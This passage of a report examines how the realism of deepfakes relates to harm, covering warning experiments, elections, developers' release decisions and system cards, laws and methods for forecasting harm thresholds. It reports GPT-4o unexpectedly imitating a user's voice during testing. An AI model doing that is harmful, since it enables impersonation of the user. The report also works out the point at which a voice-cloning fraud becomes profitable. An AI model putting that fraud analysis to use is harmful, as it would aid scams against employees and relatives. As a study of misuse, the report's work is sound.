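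Before watching the video, viewers received either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific statement that this video was a deepfake. The table shows how guilty the 275 participants in the second experiment thought the official was, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

| Video | No warning | General warning | Told that the video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
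| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 | not tested | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the real recording. The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect, though this estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Even participants who said they believed the warning were still influenced by the video.

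Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may have encouraged this. The official was fictional and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video, so some may have answered as if they were following a story. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of the problem in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Everyone read a detailed account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver, while a control group had only the written account. Viewers who had read a warning still thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. But the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so giving the accusation a little weight was reasonable.

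In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. This introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did. Even when participants were warned and told about the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the effect it had when they received no warning and the witness was introduced as a doctor. The first experiment gave weak evidence that realism matters. British participants found the accusation more convincing from a witness with an Indian accent than from one with a British accent, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants noticed more flaws in the accent they knew best. The difference was small compared with the effect of the warning.

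If warned viewers respond like people who see through a fake at once, these results suggest that even the crudest fakes meant to persuade do perhaps a third or half of the maximum harm. The comparison isn't exact, because people may laugh at a bad fake but not at a good one with a label. In March 2022 a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender. It was so poor that it was unlikely to fool many people, and he dismissed it as childish.

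### Did the election disaster arrive?

Before the 2024 elections, many researchers and journalists warned that deepfakes could change the results. Raza argues that they did not, and found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively altered the outcome of that year's major votes in the US, India, Indonesia, the UK and the European Union. Many political fakes circulated, including one that digitally recreated the late Indonesian president Suharto, but journalists and ordinary users exposed most of them.

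This is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weaker evidence that political deepfakes do little harm. A fake could move thousands of votes without anyone being able to prove that it decided an election, and it could ruin a candidate's reputation without changing who won.

Raza limits the claim to video, and the best-known counterexample is audio. A faked recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka spread online two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, when the media were barred from covering the campaign. Raza accepts that where synthetic media has plausibly affected an election, it has been audio. Quality could explain this, since convincing fake voices came earlier than convincing fake video. But a supposedly secret recording is also easier to fake, because listeners expect it to sound bad.

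Timing is another reason for caution, because video generators made their biggest advance in 2025, after the elections that Raza examines. In the 2026 test by Liang and colleagues, reviewers missed most of one commercial generator's crisis clips. But the older fakes in the experiment by Cooke and colleagues could already fool people who were scrolling quickly. Forgers in 2024 therefore had usable video, yet it did not swing a national election, which suggests that realism was not the main obstacle.

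Realism may matter more in a war. Viewers can seldom check what has happened at the front, and soldiers or civilians may act on a false order before anyone can correct it. A fake that people believe for an hour could do serious harm, whereas a political campaign usually leaves time for a denial. The 2022 surrender video might have been far more dangerous if it had been more convincing.

### The liar's dividend

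The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is a deepfake even if nobody has made one, and the claim is more plausible if people think deepfakes are easy to make.

Suppose a viewer starts out thinking that a politician is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If he is guilty, there is a 10% chance that a real video will surface. If he is innocent, there is a chance f that somebody will release a convincing fake. Ignoring fakes of guilty politicians, a viewer who then sees such a video should think it genuine with probability

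P(genuine) = 0.10 / (0.10 + f)

If the viewer thinks f is 0.1%, they should judge the video 99% likely to be genuine. At 1% that falls to 91%, and at 10% to 50%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the liar's dividend depends more on what viewers believe about fakes than on how realistic the fakes are. News coverage of one impressive deepfake could quickly raise viewers' estimates of f, even if hardly anyone could make another.

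The bribery experiment measured a very similar effect. Telling people that the real recording was a deepfake lowered their average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, and just reminding them that deepfakes exist lowered it to 1.49. In a later experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, a false warning lowered the rating from 2.00 to 1.56, but that drop could be due to chance. The warnings came from the researchers, and people would presumably be more sceptical of a denial from the accused.

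There are also signs of this doubt outside the bribery experiment. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, which found that the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the false claim that real footage was a deepfake. In the third experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?*, only 47% of people who watched the unaltered recording said it was unaltered.

The same doubt may do harm in other cases, but it can help victims of fake sexual images. A woman who says that such an image of her is fake is more likely to be believed if people know how easy these images are to make.

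### Likely shapes of the harm curves

The shapes below are judgements, because few studies test more than two levels of fidelity and most measure belief or detection instead of harm.

| Harm | Who has to accept the fake | Likely shape as fidelity rises | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating an executive or relative for money | An employee or family member | Low at first, then steep | Known cases, with few records of failed attempts |
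| Passing an automated identity check | Software with a fixed cutoff | Close to a step, until the company changes the check | Mostly theory |
| Forged receipts and damage photographs | A clerk or claims handler | Steep once text and details look right | Detection tests, but no fraud figures |
| Humiliation with sexual images | Nobody | High once the victim is recognisable, then a gentle rise | Victims' accounts |
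| Sexual blackmail | People the victim fears will see the image | Starts above zero, then rises as denials become harder to believe | Victims' accounts |
| Production of AI abuse videos | Nobody, but offenders want realism | Steep, though easier access explains part of the rise | Counts that exclude unrealistic videos |
| Confusing child-abuse investigators | Analysts and police | Near zero, then steep | Analysts' observations |
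| Political persuasion | Nobody, though belief adds to the effect | Starts well above zero, then a gentle rise | Experiments with fictional cases or neutral content |
| False orders or reports in a war | People who must act quickly | Possibly steep | Detection tests and one failed fake |
| Dismissing real evidence as fake | Nobody | No fixed shape, because it follows beliefs about what fakes can do | Experiments with false warnings |

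## How developers and lawmakers have treated realism so far

OpenAI tested several levels of output quality in 2019 and 2020 by comparing readers' reactions to news stories written by language models of increasing size. One of the results influenced a release decision, but those models are long obsolete. Four of OpenAI's recent system cards for image, voice and video generators contain no comparable test.

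### Text: GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model's four versions in stages over nine months because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), came out immediately.

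Before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found text from that version and the next two largest. Each model wrote 300 continuations of the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Software removed advertisements and other clutter, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

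| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

Each model was about twice the size of the one before, but the second gain in credibility was less than a third of the first and was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the small gain made it "more inclined" to release the largest model.

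That reasoning has some gaps. Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to confirm the difference. The average also doesn't show how well the best stories scored. Nineteen readers gave the largest model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest, though that difference could also be due to chance. A credibility score also doesn't measure how close misuse is to breaking even.

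A story can also pass as human-written without being credible. Many readers could not follow the logic of the stories, and some suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written them. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

The score was only one of OpenAI's reasons. The company had also found little evidence of misuse and knew that motivated people could build a similar model themselves. People on the forums it monitored discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had written any code to do so. Solaiman and colleagues thought an easy-to-use interface could change that, as had happened with face-swapping apps.

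In 2020 OpenAI tested how well people could detect news articles written by GPT-3, using eight versions of the model that ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each version, about 80 Americans read articles of roughly 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. OpenAI excluded "I don't know" answers when it calculated accuracy.

Readers correctly judged whether an article was written by a machine about 86% of the time when the machine articles came from a deliberately bad model. Accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest ordinary version to 52% for the largest, but the decline was uneven, with 61% for the second-smallest version and 68% for the third. OpenAI fitted a power law to the results, a curve on which every doubling in model size multiplies accuracy by the same factor. A developer might try to extend this curve to predict accuracy for a model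 that does not exist yet.

For the largest model, the 95% confidence interval for readers' accuracy was 49% to 54%. This is fairly strong evidence that they were close to guessing, which would give 50%. Average accuracy was again 52% on articles of about 500 words, though the estimate was less precise.

OpenAI called this result a concerning milestone but did not expect an immediate jump in misuse. Since GPT-2's release, it had seen few people experiment with misuse and no successful attempts. It thought the main obstacle was reliability. If a propaganda bot writes sensibly 99% of the time, someone still has to read everything to catch the other 1%. OpenAI therefore expected the harm threshold for this kind of misuse to depend on how much human labour a model saved. Short news articles could pass the perceptual threshold well before a model saved enough labour to reach the harm threshold.

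### Voice: Voice Engine, VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice

OpenAI and Microsoft held back voice models without publishing a curve of this kind. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) introduced Voice Engine, which could clone a speaker's voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 but gave only a small group of partners access to the cloning feature. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated and prevent individual users from making their own clones. OpenAI added a watermark and monitored how partners used the model.

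OpenAI's announcement describes the voices as realistic but includes no listening test. The company urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identity, and said any wide release should include a "no-go voice list" to block clones that sound too much like prominent people.

OpenAI had already released the same technology with preset voices. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a service for developers since that November. Both used voices based on professional actors. OpenAI was therefore willing to give the public realistic voices, but not the ability to imitate a person of their choice. Preset voices would still suit a scam that needs a believable voice but not a particular person's.

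In mid-2024, Microsoft similarly said it had no plans to release VALL-E 2, a model that could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, because people might use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice-identification systems. Microsoft's researchers reported that the model was the first of its kind to reach "human parity". Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* explains that this meant its speech matched or exceeded the quality of human speech on the benchmarks Microsoft used.

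Human parity on a benchmark doesn't show how often a relative or a bank's software would accept a cloned voice. The researchers also noted that the clone's quality depended on the length and quality of the speech sample and on background noise. Still, Microsoft's decision is a clear example of a developer withholding a model and citing both its high realism and the risk of impersonation.

Neither decision kept good voice clones off the market. Low-cost commercial cloning had spread in 2023, and in October 2024, a few months after Microsoft's announcement, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners could barely tell ElevenLabs clones from real people in short, cleaned-up recordings. Withholding one model can still keep a better or cheaper tool from criminals for a while, and OpenAI hoped its preview would prompt banks and the public to prepare. But the effect on fraud was probably small because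 similar tools were already on sale.

Microsoft took a different approach the following year. According to the log on the project page for *VibeVoice* (2025), the company published the code on 25 August 2025 for a text-to-speech model that could produce up to 90 minutes of speech with four different speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

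Anyone who had downloaded the code could keep it, so the removal could only limit further spread. Microsoft did not describe the misuse or say how common it was, so the episode can't show whether misuse began because the voices were so realistic or because the tool was free and could handle long recordings. In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller model for real-time speech and added experimental voices.

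### What recent system cards measure

OpenAI has named realism as a risk in several system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Its *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) lists photorealism among the capabilities that create new risks. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers a video generator, and the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a pair of voice models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) cover still images.

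| Model | Realism or likeness risk that OpenAI names | What its published safety tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Misuse of likeness and deception | Unsafe videos blocked, and harmless ones wrongly blocked |
| Images 2.0 | More convincing deepfakes | Rule-breaking images caught |
| GPT-Live | Impersonation and voice cloning | Safety of replies to difficult spoken prompts |
| Images 2.5 | More convincing deepfakes | Hostile prompts that still produce an unsafe image |

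None of the four cards reports how often people mistake the output for real, or how closely it resembles a particular person. OpenAI may have tested both privately. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists newer cards for Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1.

In its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI warns in almost the same words that "heightened realism" could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards, then tests the safeguards. For Images 2.0, it wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The model's standard mode made 685 such images, and the safeguards caught all but 27. For Images 2.5, 1.09% of hostile prompts in one version and 1.41% in the other would have led to a user seeing an unsafe image, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences were not statistically significant.

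These tests are useful because a blocked deepfake can't fool anyone, but they count a crude image and a flawless one as equal failures if both break the rules. They also don't catch harmless-looking images that someone could misuse. A picture of a cracked phone screen probably breaks no rule, but a dishonest customer could use it to claim a refund. A new model could make such pictures far more convincing and still get the same score.

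OpenAI doesn't publish a separate failure rate for deepfakes of real people either. In the Images 2.5 results, "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" are in a catch-all category with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Unsafe images got through for about 1.6% of the prompts in that category. All these rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't show how often ordinary use produces unsafe images. But OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says people make 4 billion images a week with its tools, so even one harmful image in 100,000 would mean 40,000 a week.

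OpenAI examined biological risks much more directly, by testing what its image models could help someone do. For Images 2.0, it tried to generate pictures that would help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to check them. The expert found that a few were accurate enough to help. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests designed for language models by having the generator write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, then grading the answer. The published tests for realism, by contrast, cover only whether the safeguards work.

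With Sora 2, OpenAI dealt with the use of people's likenesses mainly by restricting what users could make. At launch, it blocked video uploads and limited uploads of images showing photorealistic people. Users also could not generate videos of real people who had not consented through a feature called cameo. In OpenAI's tests, the safeguards stopped 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe output, depending on the category. The categories included sexual content with and without a real person's likeness, but not fraud or impersonation.

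The GPT-Live voice models can listen and speak at the same time, which lets them follow pauses and interruptions. Li and colleagues found that spoken AI systems from 2025 were weakest at rhythm, emotion and small hesitations, so this change could help a voice pass as human in conversation. The models' system card doesn't include a test of this. OpenAI's testers did try voice cloning and impersonation, and found that the models already followed the company's policies on both. OpenAI concentrated its safety work on other problems. IT Brief UK reports that GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against copying a real person. Three weeks after launch, OpenAI began adding an inaudible watermark to supported audio, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

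OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists "unauthorized voice generation" among the risks the company evaluated. Futurism describes a clip from that evaluation in which ChatGPT shouted "No!" and then continued in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that human-sounding synthetic voices could increase fraud through impersonation.

Developers measure realism in other contexts, as Runway did when it launched a new feature. They also use likeness as a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* quotes a customer who praises the model for changing a picture without losing the character or "visual identity" of the original.

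### What the safety frameworks track

Some developers also have a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Realism and likeness are not among them. A group of OpenAI staff who review launches decided that GPT-Live could not plausibly count as "High" in any of the three, but that is not evidence of how well its voices might deceive people.

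The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and now handles persuasion mainly through its usage rules and monitoring. It was the framework's closest category to these harms, although making a persuasive argument is different from making a photograph that looks real.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes a little closer to addressing realism. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to a list of risks that includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. The category concerns a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they interact with it. A chatbot that talks people into sending money might qualify, but an image generator would not qualify just because its pictures look real, even if a criminal used them in the same scam.

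These frameworks omit realism partly because of the scale of harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Gallup estimates that US losses to scams of all kinds in 2025 were $68 billion, well below that threshold. Sexual deepfakes can devastate thousands of people without causing a death or a large financial loss. Realism could therefore cause a great deal of harm and still not qualify as a tracked risk under these definitions.

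### Laws with a realism test

Some lawmakers have written a perceptual threshold into law, though not a numerical one. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI-generated images under the term "digital forgeries". To count as a digital forgery, an image must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove, among other things, that the publisher intended or caused harm.

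The definition requires both general realism and likeness. At trial, the jury decides whether an image meets it, or the judge if there is no jury. Platforms may also have to assess reported images, and much faster, because since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

The phrase "reasonable person" leaves the test unclear because people's ability to spot a fake depends heavily on how they view it. Jurors will usually know that the image is fake before they see it, so they may notice flaws that a casual viewer would miss. The wording also doesn't specify whether courts should consider a label or a public request to a chatbot that appears beside the image. A court that considers only the picture could treat many of the Grok images as forgeries, even though everyone on the page knew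 where they came from.

The test fits blackmail and false rumours better than humiliation. A crude sexual image may badly hurt the person it shows but fall outside the definition of a digital forgery because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Other laws, such as those on harassment, might still apply.

American law on child sexual abuse images has used a similar test since 2003. An earlier law banned images that appeared to show a minor, even if no real child was involved. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down that ban as too broad a restriction on speech, so Congress replaced it with a ban on computer-generated images that an ordinary person would take to show an actual minor. This definition excludes drawings and cartoons, but obscene ones can fall under a separate offence.

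English law also distinguishes between realistic and unrealistic images. An image that appears to be a photograph of a child counts as a "pseudo-photograph", which the law treats much like a real photograph. Possessing some drawings and other images that are clearly not photographs is a separate offence with a lower maximum sentence. Realism therefore affects which crime someone has committed more than whether they committed one. This approach fits the evidence on how abuse material does harm better.

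The EU AI Act uses realism to decide when someone must disclose that content is artificial. It defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Those who use AI professionally to make such content must disclose that it is artificial, but the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, which national authorities enforce.

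The Act's definition does not specify who that "person" is. An older adult may well believe a generated face is real when a younger one would not, and the definition could cover content that fools either of them. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether to apply the standard of an average viewer. Companies that supply generators must also mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect, regardless of how realistic it looks.

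Under all these definitions, the law can cover more fakes as generators improve, even if its wording stays the same. The same request might have produced an obvious fake in 2022, which falls outside the American definition of a digital forgery, and an image that meets the definition in 2026. Because the EU also requires resemblance, a romance scammer's invented face probably isn't a deep fake under the Act if it resembles no existing person, even if it looks entirely real.

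## Anticipating a harm before it appears

A developer that wants safeguards ready before a harm begins must work out which misuse better fakes would make possible, how good the fakes must be, and when generators will reach that quality. One way is to identify the misuse and the people or systems that would check the fakes, estimate the quality needed to get past them, project the quality of future models, and monitor practical conditions such as cost. Researchers have tried the first step in full and parts of the others, mostly for different purposes. Combining the steps to forecast when a specific misuse will become feasible is still a proposal.

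### Naming the misuse and its checkers

In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, Bateman (2020) set out ten ways criminals might use synthetic media for financial harm. For each, he described the existing crime and how a fake could make it more effective. He then judged whether criminals would bother using one, and some of those judgements can now be checked. He repeatedly compared deepfakes with simpler methods, since a skilled mimic can already imitate a voice and rush the victim past any flaws.

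| Bateman's view in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Faked video calls could strengthen payment fraud, because poor picture quality would hide flaws | The Arup transfer of January 2024, though police think the video was prerecorded |
| Cloned-relative scams take a lot of work and would stay less common than indiscriminate ones | "Distress" scams made up about 0.6% of AI-labelled losses in the US in 2025 |
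| Blackmailers were unlikely to switch to deepfakes on a large scale, because existing methods paid well | Unclear, because many victims stay silent |
| Automating cloned phone calls would be complex and novel | By 2026 researchers were testing automated scam calls on thousands of people |

Bateman judged the economics of fraud well, but the technical obstacle he named did not last.

His scenarios identify the target but seldom what the target checks. For example, a fraudster might phone a payroll clerk in a manager's cloned voice and ask for the manager's salary to go to a new account. The clerk may listen to the voice, look at the number on the screen and ask for a form, but better cloning helps the fraudster only with the voice.

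Checkers can also disagree about the same voice. *Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?* reports that people could not tell a professional mimic from the real speakers, but an older speaker-recognition program still rejected the mimic. In Tang and Groh's test, by contrast, voice clones passed the best programs far more often than they convinced listeners. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate for each checker.

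### Estimating the fidelity a misuse needs

The second step needs a stand-in for a model that does not exist yet, and the simplest is a genuine recording. If the manager's real voice, reading the fraudster's script, persuades only 3% of clerks, better cloning can't help this fraud much. The tax calls at Arizona State University served as a test of this kind, and even the recorded human voice tricked very few people. A fake could still persuade more people than a genuine recording, since people have accepted some generated faces as real more often than photographs.

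Finding the harm threshold requires samples at several levels of quality below the real thing. For speech, telephone engineers already have a standard tool for making them. ITU (2023), the United Nations telecoms agency, describes a unit that adds controlled amounts of noise to speech. Engineers have long used it to create reference points for listening tests, but nobody appears to have used it to forecast fraud.

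*Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* (Fan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to the kind a forecaster would need. In it, 53 Chinese students listened to pairs of real recordings and said whether the same woman was speaking in both. They were right 85.7% of the time when both recordings were high quality, 74.9% when both came from a landline, and 61.0% when one was high quality and the other came from a landline. Adding noise to high-quality recordings lowered accuracy to 78.0%.

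The mixed pairs are the most relevant to the payroll call, because the clerk compares a voice on the phone with one she has heard in person. But the experiment had only four speakers, and half the speech was played backwards to test the effect of language, which probably lowered the averages. The averages also combine pairs from the same speaker with pairs from different speakers, so they don't show how often listeners would accept an impostor whose voice was degraded. Results for a landline may not apply to newer kinds of calls, since *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance* found that Zoom did not impair recognition.

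A more basic problem is that noise differs from the flaws a generator produces. Bateman expected many victims to blame a clone's flaws on a bad line. Bad sound can also make a speaker less persuasive without making listeners suspect a machine. Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* describes experiments in which more than 5,100 people rated tinny recordings as less credible than clear ones, whether the voice was human or computerised. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners gave fully synthetic speech the lowest quality ratings, yet most failed to identify any of the five synthetic clips. A curve based on perceived quality would have predicted much better detection.

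Degrading a fake can make it harder to detect. *Dynamic texture analysis for detecting fake faces in video sequences* (2020) notes that heavy compression has this effect on faked videos, for both people and software. A forecaster therefore has to assess the quality of a fake separately from the quality of the channel used to send it.

Neural codecs may provide a better stand-in. These networks compress speech and then rebuild it. Some speech generators end with the same rebuilding stage, so real speech that has passed through a codec picks up some of the same flaws as generated speech. Researchers already train detectors on such speech in place of generated speech, but *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that these detectors failed worst on codec-compressed audio, because they had learned to recognise the codec instead of the fake.

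An impersonator's voice is completely human but an imperfect likeness, so researchers can use it to test likeness alone. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, listeners could tell celebrities from their impersonators at better than chance. Even professional impersonations therefore can't stand in for a perfect clone, but they give researchers a useful data point at a lower level of likeness.

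### Projecting quality from one version to the next

In the third step, a forecaster scores successive versions of a generator and extends the trend. OpenAI's GPT-3 curve is the closest published example, but it covers different sizes of one text model rather than releases over several years.

Scores from different years are hard to compare. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports doubts about whether mean opinion scores are still reliable now that synthetic speech is so good. Ratings also depend on what else is in the test. For example, good clones made Lavan and colleagues' listeners doubt real voices. One solution is to include the same set of degraded real recordings in every test and ask listeners which one each new clone most resembles. This places each clone on a scale that stays fixed as the models change.

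The error band has to account for the small number of versions as well as chance differences between listeners. It should also allow for a break in the trend, which listening tests on past versions can't rule out.

### Cost, speed, sample length and open models

Some leading indicators can be measured without a listening test. For voice cloning, the most useful may be how much recorded speech the software needs. In 2020, according to Bateman, one leading seller said it could clone a voice convincingly from five minutes of speech and passably from one, while other programs made very crude copies from three seconds. OpenAI's Voice Engine used 15 seconds in 2024, and Lyu now puts the requirement at a few seconds. A five-minute requirement mostly limits fraudsters to imitating people who give speeches and interviews. If a few seconds are enough, they can use a voicemail greeting and so imitate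 far more people, even if the clones get no better.

These figures come from sellers and experts who did not use a common standard of quality. A better indicator would be the shortest sample needed to reach a stated acceptance rate with a stated checker.

Speed matters most for live calls. The attacker in Bateman's scenario had to type what the cloned voice would say, which makes natural conversation difficult. Live voice conversion lets the attacker speak instead. A forecaster should also consider the fraudster's time as well as the price of the model.

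The last indicator is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best commercial ones. A developer can refuse to clone a voice without consent, but it can't enforce that rule on a model running on a fraudster's own computer. The delay varies with the kind of fake, and for some misuse it may already be zero. In the video tests described earlier, open-source generators were more convincing than commercial ones for people speaking in public but less convincing for wars and disasters.

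### An invented example

Suppose researchers test the payroll call. They take real recordings of managers, pass them through a neural codec at several settings, and play them to clerks over a phone line. Fidelity runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is the untouched recording. The share of clerks who agree to change the account fits the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 7 and a steepness of 1.2:

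a(f) = 0.8 / (1 + e^(−1.2(f − 7)))

An attempt costs the fraudster $200 and a success brings in $1,000, so he breaks even when 20% of clerks agree. Solving the equation for 20% gives a fidelity of about 6.1.

Listeners rate four versions of a cloning model on the same scale, at 2.9 in June 2025, 3.6 in December 2025, 4.1 in June 2026 and 4.8 in December 2026. The best-fitting straight line through these scores rises by 1.24 a year. The table below extends that line, assuming a new version every six months.

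| Version | Projected fidelity | Clerks who agree | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4.8 | 5% | −$150 |
| June 2027 | 5.4 | 10% | −$100 |
| December 2027 | 6.0 | 19% | −$10 |
| June 2028 | 6.6 | 31% | $110 |
| December 2028 | 7.3 | 46% | $260 |

The line crosses 6.1 in late December 2027. But with only four points, the 95% range for the yearly gain runs from about 1.0 to 1.5. The cost of an attempt is also a guess. If it is anywhere from $100 to $400, break-even lies between 10% and 40% agreement, or between 5.4 and 7.0 on the fidelity scale. Combining the fastest progress with the lowest threshold gives a crossing date of March 2027, and combining the slowest with the highest gives April 2029.

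The forecast's two-year range is wide, largely because the fraudster's costs are uncertain. That uncertainty alone produces a range of about sixteen months if the pace of progress is fixed, compared with about nine months from uncertainty about the pace if the threshold is fixed at 6.1. Interviews with fraud investigators might therefore improve this forecast more than another listening test would.

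The range still leaves out some large uncertainties. It assumes that progress will be steady, that clerks will behave as they did in the test, and that the codec's flaws affect people the same way a clone's do.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The straight line in the example would be useless if generators improved in unpredictable leaps. Researchers have debated such leaps mainly in language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities" that seemed absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones.

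Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

accuracy ≈ p⁵

As p, the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They could also make image networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing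 a strict enough rule.

Several replies accept only part of this. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On four of these, involving exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. For the exam questions, this was true even when scoring gave partial credit. Once the error fell below that level, performance improved gradually, so the result is better evidence of a point where improvement starts than of a sudden leap.

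Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to add long numbers and those that had not, even when answers were scored with partial credit. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern over the course of training. Simple abilities appeared abruptly, at different moments in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

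This may explain why performance looks smooth across large collections of models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. If individual models improve suddenly at different points, averaging their results hides the jumps. A developer releasing a single model could still see one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring methods explain some reported jumps but not all.

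There is much less evidence about image, voice and video generators. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained an image generator on simple shapes, then asked it for unseen combinations of shape, colour and size. It learned each property gradually, but its success at combining them rose suddenly because the score multiplied the probabilities of getting each property right. The researchers caution that findings from coloured circles and triangles may not carry over to large commercial models.

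For harm, it matters less who is right about scoring. The formula for a five-digit answer is the one for a fraud that has to pass five equal checks. A researcher can remove the jump from a benchmark by giving partial credit, but a fraudster gets no partial credit from a clerk who nearly changed the account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a hidden score Z improves smoothly and a test records only whether it exceeds a cutoff τ:

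A = P(Z > τ)

A bank's voice check works the same way. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about fidelity, a forecaster can extend the smooth measure and then use the checker's curve to find where harm turns upward. In the payroll example, fidelity rises by the same amount with every version, but fraudsters have no reason to try until about the end of 2027. If some abilities, such as producing legible text or keeping a face the same between shots, arrive abruptly, a forecaster can't predict them from the trend.

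### Why forecasts fail

Forecasters may anticipate the wrong misuse. None of Bateman's ten scenarios involves a forged receipt or a faked photograph of damage. He foresaw false celebrity endorsements but expected them to be used to move share prices, and the FBI now finds them in ordinary investment scams. Warnings about the 2024 elections also focused on a harm that did not take the expected form.

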